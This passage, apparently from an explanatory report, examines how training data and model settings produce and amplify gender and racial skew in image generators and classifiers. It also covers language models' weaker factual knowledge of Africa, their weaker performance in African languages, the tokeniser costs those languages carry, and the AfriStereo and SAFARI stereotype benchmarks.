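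The 60–70% figure is an R², which measures how well the data predicts which words are more skewed than others. It doesn't measure whether the model exaggerates the skew, so it doesn't mean that data causes 60–70% of the bias and the model the rest. For example, suppose men appear in 55%, 60% and 70% of the training pictures for three occupations, and in 60%, 70% and 90% of the pictures a generator produces for them. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 100%, even though the generator has doubled every departure from an even split.

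Several things could explain the remaining 30–40%. A word can pick up a gender association indirectly, by often appearing with other words that have one. Girrbach and colleagues found that fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more. The order in which a program samples the data may matter, and so may errors in the gender labels. The dataset is also only a stand-in for Stable Diffusion's training data, which came from parts of LAION-5B, a later and much larger collection. Some of the remainder may come from the model itself exaggerating the associations in its data.

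The fit is also a correlation, so testing for causation would require training copies of a model on datasets that differed only in, say, the share of women among pictures of engineers, and comparing the results. Changing that share might have less effect than the line predicts, because "engineer" would still appear beside "hard hat", "foreman" and other words with male associations. Even so, such a close fit over thousands of words would be hard to explain if the data had little influence.

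No comparable figure exists for race. Girrbach and colleagues tried to produce one, but their results were inconclusive because the groups most affected by the skew, people who weren't White, appeared with too few of the words.

### Bias amplification

A model that only copied its data would be as skewed as the data. Bias amplification means that its outputs are more skewed. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure it for an occupation as

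A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where T is the percentage of women in the training images and G is the percentage in the generated ones. A positive A means that the outputs are further from an even split than the data. If 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures are women, and the model makes it 84%, A is 34 − 16 = 18 percentage points. An A of zero means only that the model is as skewed as its data.

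A model that has learned the proportions in its data correctly can still amplify a skew, because of how the system turns probabilities into answers. Suppose a program has to state the gender of a person at a stove whose face is hidden. In the training data, 70% of such people are women, so the program correctly estimates a 70% chance that this one is. If it always gives the most likely answer, it answers "woman" every time, and a 70/30 split in the data becomes 100/0 in the output. This is also the most accurate policy, since it is right 70% of the time, while answering at random in a 70/30 ratio would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

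Chatbots usually choose words at random according to their probabilities, so the less likely answer still appears sometimes. Developers often lower a setting called temperature to make the text more predictable, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which turns a 70/30 split into about 84/16.

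The cooking figures come from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), an early measurement of amplification. The researchers trained software on two collections of labelled photographs, one of activities and one of everyday objects, to label what was in each picture and the gender of the person. On average, the software's labels were more skewed than the training data by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects, though fewer than half of the activities showed amplification. For activities with a training skew beyond 70/30, the average was 7.2 points. In the training set, 87.8% of the people pictured tuning something were men, and the software labelled every such person in new pictures as a man.

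Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the amplification by forcing the software's overall gender ratios to stay close to those in the training data. This removed 40–48% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. But the training data was itself skewed, so removing all of the amplification would still have left two-thirds of the cooks as women.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) looked for the conditions under which models amplify bias. They divided small pictures of everyday things into two arbitrary classes and created artificial "groups" by inverting some of the pictures. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. A model could then classify 80% of the pictures correctly based only on whether they were inverted.

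Models consistently amplified the skew in partly biased datasets, but not when inversion was unrelated to class. Very small models amplified it strongly, probably because they could learn only the easy clue, inversion, and medium-sized models amplified it least. Amplification was also strongest early in training, before the models had learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the tasks, so that inversion was the class and the object was the group, models at first reduced the skew.

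One explanation is that models amplify bias mainly when a group is easier to recognise than what the model is supposed to judge. This explanation comes from a simple test with two classes and artificial groups, so it may not fully apply to larger systems. If it does, software that judges people from photographs is likely to amplify bias, because apparent gender and skin colour are usually much easier to see than occupation or character.

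### Changing the output without retraining

Settings that apply only after training are another source of skew in image generators. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. The user or developer can set the number of steps and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. A higher guidance scale produces pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less.

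Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept trained models fixed and changed only such settings. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of pictures showing men, the stereotyped result, rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Women's share fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. The skew kept growing after picture quality stopped improving.

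Roos and colleagues also ran tests on small datasets where they had set the skew themselves, such as handwritten digits with a usual background colour for each digit. Some models produced outputs less skewed than the data with low guidance or few steps, but amplified the skew with high guidance or many steps. Changing the settings never removed the skew completely. The researchers suggest that strong guidance pushes pictures towards the average for a category, which is usually the stereotyped version. They lean towards using a very large number of steps to reveal what a model has learned.

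A measurement of a generator's bias is therefore incomplete without the generator's settings, because two researchers who test the same model with different settings could reach opposite conclusions about whether it amplifies bias.

### Is the amplification real?

Seshadri and colleagues raised a more basic objection to many measurements of amplification. They compared training images for 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion's outputs, generating 500 pictures per occupation with each of four short prompts. The model at first seemed to amplify the skew by an average of 12.57 percentage points, but the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did.

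People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions in the training data specified it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images overall, 40% where the caption mentioned gender, and 10% where it didn't. When prompted for an engineer, the model drew women 10% of the time. This looks like strong amplification when compared with all the training images of engineers, but there is no amplification relative to the images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

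Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with closer and closer matches between captions and prompts:

| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

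The last figure overstates how closely the model follows its training data, because a prompt for "a female mechanic" will nearly always produce a woman. Among captions that didn't mention gender, the figure was 2.05 points. With both restrictions, amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for only two of the four prompts.

This is strong evidence that the first method exaggerated the problem. The outputs may still do harm, since a person who types "an engineer" still gets nine men out of ten, but the likely remedy changes. If the model is copying the captions that don't mention gender, a developer should change those captions or the pictures that go with them. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" might do little for someone who types only "engineer".

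The objection also doesn't apply to every measurement. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their marking software on answers from the same science tests, so there was no mismatch like the one between captions and prompts. Human markers were more likely to give the top score to fluent speakers than to English learners. The software widened this gap on all five questions they examined, by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4–9.0% of the original gap. So amplification does occur in at least one practical task, though the effect there was small. Marking software gives each student one score, and a system that has to choose the most likely label is more prone to exaggeration than one that draws at random.

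Many newer studies compare generators' outputs with the real world instead of with their training data. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, prompted 13 commercial image generators for pictures of people in 75 occupations. For typically male jobs, 93.0% of the pictures showed men, compared with about 81% in American labour statistics. For typically female jobs, 22.5% showed men, compared with 17.0% in the American statistics, so the pictures were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. For jobs with no strong stereotype, 68.3% showed men, compared with about 50% in reality. Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, but this pattern looks more like a general tendency to draw men than an exaggeration of existing differences.

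As Roos and colleagues point out, comparisons with the real world can't show whether a model amplified the skew in its training data or copied data that was already more skewed than the world. The 13 generators also differed widely, with men making up 46.7% of the pictures from Runway's Gen-4 and 73.3% of those from Recraft V3. Developers can evidently affect the result, though some may do so by rewriting prompts rather than changing the model.

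In *Position*, a paper calling for a science of how training shapes models, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they appear in American labour statistics. They say that matching the share of women in the training images to this target is not enough, and that no current training method reliably produces the chosen rate.

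That is compatible with what Seshadri and colleagues found. A developer who wanted 25% of generated engineers to be women, and checked only the overall share in the training data, would find 25% there but still get 10% in the output. Raising the share of women among images whose captions don't mention gender should help, but the prompt's wording and the sampling settings would also change the result. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

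Image generators seem to reproduce most of the skew in the relevant part of their training data and add a smaller amount that depends on their settings. Systems that always choose the most likely answer can add much more skew. The detailed evidence on generators comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public. Most commercial developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't compare newer systems' outputs with the data behind them.

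### "Bias is only a data problem"

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that fixing the data is not enough, because choices about the model can also create or worsen unequal results. Her two examples are the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one person's record. Both can change a model's accuracy for groups with little data.

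A model can learn a common pattern quickly and without relying on any one record, because the pattern appears in so many. A rare pattern takes longer to learn and depends on a few records, so early stopping and a strict privacy limit both tend to remove it first. In experiments by Hall and colleagues, models quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the usual link between class and group, but improved only slowly on the exceptions. A developer who stopped early to save money would have released a more biased model than one who trained longer on the same data.

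Hooker also doubts that developers can fix the data well enough. *Bias in the Machine?*, which discusses her argument, says that developers would need to know in advance which characteristics will lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Complete labels are hard to get. In the LAION-400M study, more than half of the boxes still had no racial or ethnic label after a huge labelling effort. The category "Black" also covers Nigerians, Ethiopians and African Americans, so a developer could balance the dataset by race and still have almost no pictures from Ethiopia.

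Equal numbers from each group do not guarantee equal results. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews experiments in which models treated groups unequally although the data contained no misleading link between group and answer. In one experiment, adding the same amount of noise to every group's data was enough to create a gap, and in another, greater variation within one group was enough. The paper concludes that removing bias from a dataset is difficult and may not remove it from the model.

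The data largely determines which groups a model associates with which jobs or crimes, as the LAION-400M fit suggests. Choices about model size, training time and sampling then make those associations stronger or weaker. Developers could change those choices without collecting new images, and blaming the data alone gives them an excuse not to.

### "More data fixes it"

More data of the same kind can reduce exaggeration. In experiments by Hall and colleagues, amplification fell once the training set passed a certain size, because the models could learn the true patterns more precisely. But this only brings a model closer to the skew in its data, and doesn't reduce the historical bias that Suresh and Guttag describe.

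Larger web collections can differ in content as well as size. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, an English collection of about two billion image-text pairs. The models matched photographs of faces with labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model trained on the smaller dataset ranked "criminal" first for 21.2% of Black women's faces, compared with 41.3% for the model trained on the larger one. The average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces nearly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65, while the score for "human being" across all faces fell by half.

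These results are alarming, but the test forced the model to choose from a short list of labels, and few applications would offer "criminal" as an option for a portrait. Hardly anyone captions a photograph "human being", so a model has little reason to choose that label. The increase between the two datasets is more informative than either percentage because the test was the same both times.

Two other studies, cited by Girrbach and colleagues, found more bias with LAION's two-billion-pair dataset than with the smaller one. Girrbach and colleagues read one of these studies as a sign that the make-up of a dataset matters more than its size. A comparison of two datasets can't show that every larger web crawl will make a model more biased, but it isn't safe to assume that a larger crawl will make a model fairer.

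Adding languages to a collection does not necessarily make it more balanced. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) compared almost 80,000 faces from the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B. Men were the majority in both parts, and White people were by far the largest racial group. The multilingual part was somewhat more racially diverse but had an even larger share of men. In both parts, the software used to classify the faces disproportionately linked anger with men and happiness with women. That software is unreliable for individual faces, but two separate programs for judging gender and race gave broadly similar results.

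*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested versions of CLIP extended to more languages, including Xhosa, a major language of South Africa. The extra languages made the models better at finding the right picture for a caption, but also increased stereotyping. Gender bias grew even in English, and grew more in the other languages. Xhosa and Hindi, which had the fewest captions, showed the most pronounced racial and gender skews. One possible reason is that a model with few Xhosa captions relies on associations learned from English, which would expose Xhosa speakers to stereotypes that weren't in the Xhosa data.

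A few well-chosen examples can reduce skew more than a much larger crawl. Wang and colleagues trained their marking software on about 1,400 answers per question, of which probably only 5 to 26 were top-scoring answers by English learners. Adding 20 more such answers reduced amplification from 1.19 to 0.90 percentage points, averaged over the five questions. Adding 20 copies of answers already in the data reduced it only to 1.17 points. Adding 20 AI-written answers, which combined the content of fluent speakers' best answers with the style of English learners, reduced it to 0.67 points.

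Results varied a lot between training runs, and on one of the five questions neither the real nor the AI-written answers helped. Wang and colleagues also had advantages that most developers lack, since they knew which students were learning English, had human marks for every answer, and could draw extra answers from a pool of about 140,000 per question.

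## What language models do not know about Africa, and what they cannot say in its languages

Skewed data also affects which facts a language model learns and which languages it can use. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot in Yoruba for Nigeria's fertility rate and gets a wrong figure. The model may have learned the figure and give it correctly in English but not in Yoruba, a loss of accuracy called the language effect. Or it may never have learned the figure and so be wrong in every language, which is called the knowledge effect.

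Missing knowledge about Africa and weak performance in African languages call for different remedies. Training on more Yoruba text should improve a model's performance in Yoruba, but it will teach the model Nigeria's fertility rate only if the text includes that rate.

Most tests in African languages can't separate a model's knowledge of Africa from its language ability, because they consist of translated general questions. AfriMMLU, for example, covers elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law in 16 African languages, according to *The Token Tax* (2025). A model that answers a microeconomics question in Yoruba can evidently handle Yoruba, but it may have very little knowledge of Nigeria.

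### The same question in five languages about three countries

In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) varied both the language of a question and the country it was about to measure the two effects separately. Native speakers and statisticians from Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, nearly all about population and health statistics, in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The team asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, and took the correct answers from each country's official figures. In total, they asked each model 1,500 questions.

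They tested eight models. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 are American, Mistral Large 3 is European, and Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 are Chinese. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, are much smaller models that developers adapted to African languages. The average scores were:

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
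| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The language stays the same across the English row, so the drop in accuracy of about 30 points on questions about Nigeria shows the knowledge effect. Each column shows the language effect. One question asked for the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 Nigerian health survey (15 to 49). All eight models got it right in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba.

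Asking questions in Pidgin lowers scores only slightly, even though the Pidgin Wikipedia has only about 1,600 articles, probably because a model that has learned English can read much of the language. Questions about Nigeria asked in Yoruba had the lowest score in the table, even though Yoruba and Nigeria often appear together in text.

On average, the country a question is about affects accuracy more than the language it is asked in, but by much less than three to one. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect dominates, because 30 points is more than three times the 9 points by which accuracy on Nigerian questions falls in Yoruba. That comparison understates the language effect, because a model that gets only 20% right in English has little room to drop. On British and American questions, where the models do better in English, accuracy falls by 22 to 24 points in Yoruba.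 The proportional loss is similar for all three countries, with accuracy in Yoruba at 53–56% of accuracy in English. The gap between countries is larger, with accuracy on Nigeria in English at about 40% of accuracy on the UK or US.

The conclusion holds more firmly for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered questions about the UK and US nearly as well in the four Nigerian languages as in English, with differences ranging from a 6-point loss to a 3-point gain. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, or about two-thirds of their accuracy. In English, the three American models scored 66–79% on the UK and US but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria. The highest score on Nigeria in any language was 31%, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo. That was three points above its English score, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

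### What the test of English answers can show

A model might understand a Yoruba question and have the relevant fact, but be unable to write the answer in Yoruba. To test this, Afolabi and colleagues repeated the Nigerian questions in each language and told the models to answer in English. The scores hardly changed. The Hausa score fell by 0.9 points, and the Yoruba score rose by 1.9, the largest gain.

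A model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba may still know the fact, though they infer that it doesn't. When answering in English, the models got only about 13% of the Yoruba questions right, compared with 20% when the questions were in English too. So on about 7% of the questions, the models could produce the fact in response to English but not Yoruba. Writing in Yoruba can't explain this gap, because the answers were in English both times. The models may have misread the Yoruba questions, or failed to connect them with something they had learned in English.

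A model that answers a question wrongly in English may still have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. The knowledge effect as measured here includes both missing facts and facts the model cannot retrieve.

### Why Nigerian statistics are missing

The obvious explanation is that the training data contains less text about Nigeria, including in English. *What AI chatbots really think about Africa* (Makura, 2025) reports that under 3% of English Wikipedia articles are about Africa. Afolabi and colleagues doubt that online prominence is the cause, because the models scored almost the same on the US as on the UK, although the US is far more prominent. But both countries already have extensive online coverage, and adding more may stop helping after a certain point. Nigeria could still be well below that point.

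Their own explanation is the form of the data. All the figures are public, but they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running prose. This is plausible but untested. British statistics also come in tables, so the explanation probably holds only if journalists and others repeat British figures in prose more often than Nigerian ones.

Models don't seem to score consistently better on the country where they were built. The three American models scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the US than on the UK.

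Adapting a small model to Nigerian languages did not teach it the facts either. N-ATLaS, which a Nigerian company developed with the federal government, was trained on roughly 200,000 Igbo examples, as many as in Hausa or Yoruba. It still scored only 6% in Igbo and 15% in English. The team didn't test an unadapted model of the same size, so the results don't show whether the adaptation helped a little.

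### One survey, one judge and no web search

The 100 Nigerian questions cover far fewer than 100 independent facts, because 81 of them come from a single report on the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. A model's score therefore depended mostly on whether it had learned the contents of that report. Across all models and languages, accuracy was 8.6% on those 81 questions and 59.8% on the eleven about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for.

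The survey's final report came out in 2025, so some models, such as AfroLlama-V1 from 2024, may be too old to include it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, with 9.2% of answers correct. But only three questions draw on that census, which is too few to show whether the models' age explains their poor results.

Claude Opus 5 marked all the answers, including its own, and nobody checked its marks against a human's or a second model's. Favouritism is unlikely to have changed the main result, because most answers are short figures and GPT-5.6 averaged three points more than Claude in the Nigerian languages. It is harder to rule out that Claude misread some Yoruba or Igbo answers.

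The models also had to answer from memory, so the scores reflect what they learned in training. Many chatbots now search the web and could give better answers, since the figures are all public and a search might find most of them. Afolabi and colleagues recommend giving models access to official tables but did not test how much that would help.

### From Nigeria to 54 countries

To avoid relying on one survey, the team also built 118 to 125 English questions for each of the 54 African countries, taking the statistics from World Bank and health-survey databases. Of the 6,689 questions, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of those on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. With so few questions per country, most of the differences among the countries between those two could be due to chance.

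Part of the difference between how models perform on culture and on statistics is not specific to Africa, because language models struggle with exact numbers everywhere. Afolabi and colleagues cite a study of American counties in which models got 56.8% of narrative questions right but under 15.5% of numerical ones. The comparison between Nigeria, the UK and the US is better evidence of a geographical gap, because all three sets of questions cover the same kinds of numbers.

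The 96% for culture also needs care. These questions concern well-known facts such as landmarks, which an encyclopaedia would cover. Everyday life is harder.

### Everyday culture

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests models' knowledge of everyday culture in 15 languages from 12 African countries. Native speakers living in those countries supplied pictures, many of them their own, and wrote about 500 four-choice questions per language, in both that language and English. The paper evaluates five models that accept pictures on these questions and on two text-only tests, AfriMMLU and AfriXNLI, the second of which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Both come from *IrokoBench* (2024), a collection of tests for African languages. Neither covers all 15 languages, so comparisons with the culture test are rough.

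Switching from English to an African language lowered the models' scores by 2 to 20 points on culture and by 11 to 47 points on the text-only tests. Tonja and colleagues conclude that language understanding is the main limitation. Afolabi and colleagues, who found the opposite for statistics, explain the difference by the type of fact. Models have learned much about everyday culture from the web but few Nigerian statistics, so an unfamiliar language can lower their scores more on culture than on statistics.

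That explanation is reasonable, but the choice of models matters at least as much. Four of the five were small open models with between 2 and 7 billion adjustable values. One of them, a 7-billion version of Qwen, scored 49.8% on culture questions in English but only 31.3% in African languages, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Language is clearly a large obstacle for such a model. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one large commercial model, fell only from 78.7% to 76.3%.

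The study also has no equivalent of the British and American questions in NaijaFacts. It compares the loss from switching language on one test with the same loss on other tests, so it does not measure missing knowledge directly. Gemini got 21% of the cultural questions wrong in English, nearly nine times its loss from switching to an African language, though some of those errors may come from misreading a picture. For the strongest models, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

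Multiple choice makes the task much easier. Without answer options, Gemini scored 38% in English, and most of the smaller models' scores in African languages were close to zero. Someone who asks a chatbot about a local dish or ceremony doesn't supply four options, so the lower scores probably better reflect real use.

### Paying by the token

Even when a model gives equally good answers in two languages, one may cost more to use. Before a model processes text, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers build the tokeniser's vocabulary from sample text, and letter sequences that occur often get their own token. Because English dominates the samples, a common English word usually takes one token, while a Yoruba word is more likely to take two or three. Text in a rare script can be split into single bytes, which are smaller than a letter.

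Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted the tokens in about 1,000 professionally translated sentences, using 11 tokenisers and 19 African languages, with a twentieth measured on news text. Every African language needed more tokens per word than English with every tokeniser. The figures for GPT-5 and for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, include:

| Language | Tokens per word, GPT-5 | Ratio to English, GPT-5 | Ratio to English, Gemma 4 |
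|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| Amharic (Ethiopic script) | 8.97 | 7.36 | 2.47 |
| Bambara (N'Ko script) | 10.86 | 8.92 | 8.73 |

One NaijaFacts question, on what the initials of Nigeria's population commission stand for, has ten words in both English and Yoruba. At these average rates, GPT-5 would split it into about 12 tokens in English and 23 in Yoruba. Companies charge developers by the token, and a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an answer with nearly twice as many tokens costs nearly twice as much and takes nearly twice as long to appear. It also uses more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. A 128,000-token window holds about 105,000 words of English but only 57,000 of Yoruba.

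Somide estimates that a service answering a million queries a month on GPT-5, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 of output, would pay about $183,000 a year in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic.

The Amharic estimate is probably too high, because the ratios compare words rather than whole sentences, and some languages use one word where English uses several. The ratio for Zulu is 2.26, but if a sentence of 20 English words takes only 12 in Zulu, the measured rates give 24 tokens in English and 33 in Zulu, or about 1.35 times as many. Somide acknowledges that word counts inflate the figures for such languages, but still uses them to calculate costs. Amharic also attaches prepositions and pronouns to other words, so its true ratio is likely to be well below 7.36, though still large.

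On the same Amharic text, Gemma 4's tokeniser used 3.04 tokens per word, about a third of GPT-5's 8.97. Most of the extra tokens Amharic needs therefore result from how developers built the vocabulary, and developers can reduce them. A bigger vocabulary isn't enough if it leaves out the script. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and still handles N'Ko badly. Qwen 3 has only 152,000 but, relative to English, needs about a third fewer tokens per word of N'Ko than Gemma 4 does.

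High token counts don't necessarily go with poor answers. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation between token ratios and the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 (r = 0.04). GPT-4o averaged 59.3% in Amharic and 37.0% in Wolof, which needs few tokens but is scarce in training data. The correlation doesn't support Somide's conclusion that developers can pick a more efficient tokeniser without expecting worse answers. A tokeniser comes with a particular model, and comparing languages within GPT-4o doesn't show whether Gemma 4's Amharic is as good as GPT-5's.

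### Where the gap has closed

The largest commercial models have become much better at understanding the major African languages. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported that accuracy on a Yoruba test of truthfulness had risen from 28.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51.1% with GPT-4o. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page listed five Claude models' scores on translated general-knowledge questions, as a percentage of each model's English score. The scores for Yoruba ranged from 46.1% for the weakest model to 78.9% for the strongest, and those for Swahili from 64.7% to 89.5%.

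The NaijaFacts results suggest that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 have since closed most of the remaining gap, at least for factual questions in Nigeria's main languages. However, the tests differ too much to show a single trend, and the averages include Pidgin, which is easy for the models. Models still do worse in Yoruba. On Nigerian questions, GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English and 22% in Yoruba, while Grok 4.6 scored 29% and 19%. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, that output quality varies by language.

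Progress is less even across tasks. *AfroBench* (2023) combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks in 64 African languages, and has a leaderboard for a shorter version with seven tasks in 14 languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* gives results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, which averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. In the African languages, it scored only about 3 points lower at recognising what a user wants, but 22 points lower at mathematics and 26 at translation, the widest gap. Most of the seven tasks require a model only to understand a language and choose an answer, while translation into African languages also requires it to write them well.

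Open models, which a university or small company can run on its own computers, are further behind but improving. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 43.5 in the African languages on the same test, and Gemma 3, at the same size, averaged 52.6. Both scored around 80 in English, so the gap between English and the African languages narrowed.

The gap remains wide for languages with less text. On AfriMMLU, GPT-4o scored 76.8% in Swahili but 41.8% in Twi and 34.8% in Wolof, the last only about ten points better than guessing. Newer models probably score higher, but the strong recent results in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba do not indicate by how much, because those languages have far more text to learn from. Even AfroBench covers only 64 languages, about 3% of those spoken in Africa, and most of the others have no test.

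## Stereotypes in generated text, and how far safety training removes them

A language model may learn the stereotype that the Igbo are business-minded even if it learns few statistics about Nigeria, because stereotypes turn up in jokes, novels and comment threads, whereas a fertility rate may appear in only one table. Developers use post-training to keep stereotypes out of a chatbot's answers. Until recently it was hard to check how well this works for African groups, because the usual tests hardly mention them.

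### What American tests leave out

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, were developed in the United States and sort people into broad categories such as race and gender. StereoSet covers seven African nationalities, but its stereotypes about them came only from participants in the United States, as Verma, Ammah and colleagues point out in *SAFARI* (2026). Such items can show whether a model has learned how Americans see an African country, but not whether it has learned the generalisations that Kenyans, Nigerians and Ghanaians make about one another, such as linking the Kikuyu of Kenya or the Igbo of Nigeria with love of money, or the Ewe of Ghana with witchcraft.

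A model could therefore treat "Black" and "White" identically, show no bias on an American test, and still treat Kikuyu and Luo people differently. For a company that uses a chatbot in Nairobi, how the model treats Kikuyu and Luo people may matter more.

### Asking people what others say

*AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) collected stereotypes through an online survey, in English and French, of 107 unpaid volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. The volunteers, recruited through social media and personal contacts, wrote down stereotypes about gender, age, profession, ethnicity and religion, and could add others. The team translated the French answers into English, split each statement into a group and an attribute, and ended up with 1,163 stereotypes.

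Nigerians made up 68% of the volunteers, while only about a dozen came from Senegal. Nearly half of the volunteers were between 26 and 35, and most lived in cities. Only 184 of the stereotypes concern ethnic groups. The team also used AI to write another 3,917 stereotypes, but did not use these in the tests described below.

SAFARI reached a wider range of people. Google researchers worked with two African organisations, Mantaray and RAIN Africa, to interview 410 people by telephone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They set quotas for the main ethnic groups, and the participants belonged to 56 groups. An interviewer who spoke their preferred language asked each participant for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their society, with no more than three about any one group. Participants also rated how offensive and how common each stereotype was.

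The resulting collection has 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 other languages. More than half of the English ones (1,919) concern ethnic groups. Three-quarters of the 327 stereotypes about professions came from Ghana, and many of these portrayed police as corrupt and politicians as liars, while stereotypes about race and nationality were unusually prominent in South Africa.

Telephone interviews suit languages that people speak more than they write, although they miss people without a reliable connection. Many interviewers spoke a language fluently but couldn't write it well, and standard keyboards lacked some of the letters. So they took notes in English, except in Swahili, and professional linguists later translated the notes back. Most of the Twi and Hausa sentences in SAFARI are therefore translations of English notes. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded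 less offensive in English, so these sentences may be milder than what people originally said.

### Which of two sentences is more probable?

To test models, Le Beux and colleagues followed StereoSet and paired each stereotype with its opposite. One of the milder pairs is "Igbo people are business-oriented" and "Igbo people are not business-oriented". A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, which software finds by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The score for a pair is

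score = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite)

If a model gives the first sentence a probability of 6 in a billion and the second 2 in a billion, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. This is above zero, so the pair counts as a preference for the stereotype. The bias preference ratio is the share of pairs with a score above zero. A ratio of 0.5 should mean no overall preference, and 0.78 means the model favoured the stereotype in 78% of pairs.

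The method needs direct access to a model's probabilities, which ruled out the main commercial chatbots. The team tested eleven open models from 2019 to 2024, none with more than 7 billion adjustable values:

| Model | Year | Preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT (financial text) | 2019 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2019 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2019 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | 0.71 |
| BioGPT Large (biomedical text) | 2022 | 0.55 |
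| Flan-T5-Large | 2022 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 0.75 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2024 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 0.78 |

The preference was statistically significant in every model except the two specialised ones. Le Beux and colleagues conclude that newer models are at least as biased as older ones.

However, 0.5 is probably the wrong baseline. Adding "not" makes a sentence longer, and each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one. Suppose a model gives "not" a 10% chance after "Igbo people are", and considers "business-oriented" equally likely with or without it. The stereotype is then ten times as probable as its opposite, and the pair counts as biased. The same model would also give "bakers are business-oriented" a higher probability than its negation. Similarly, "caring" is a more common word than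 "uncaring", whichever group comes before it.

Comparing groups would remove much of this problem. If the gap between the two sentences is larger for Igbo people than for Yoruba people, the model has probably learned something about the Igbo. The published ratios don't include that comparison. Qwen 2.5 favoured the stereotype in every pair about professions, and a result that lopsided is at least as likely to come from the wording as from prejudice.

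The models also showed less consistent preferences on ethnicity than on age and profession. But beliefs such as "Doctors are intelligent" are not particularly African, so the ratios are weak evidence about the gap AfriStereo was meant to fill. AfriStereo's list of stereotypes seems more valuable than its scoring method.

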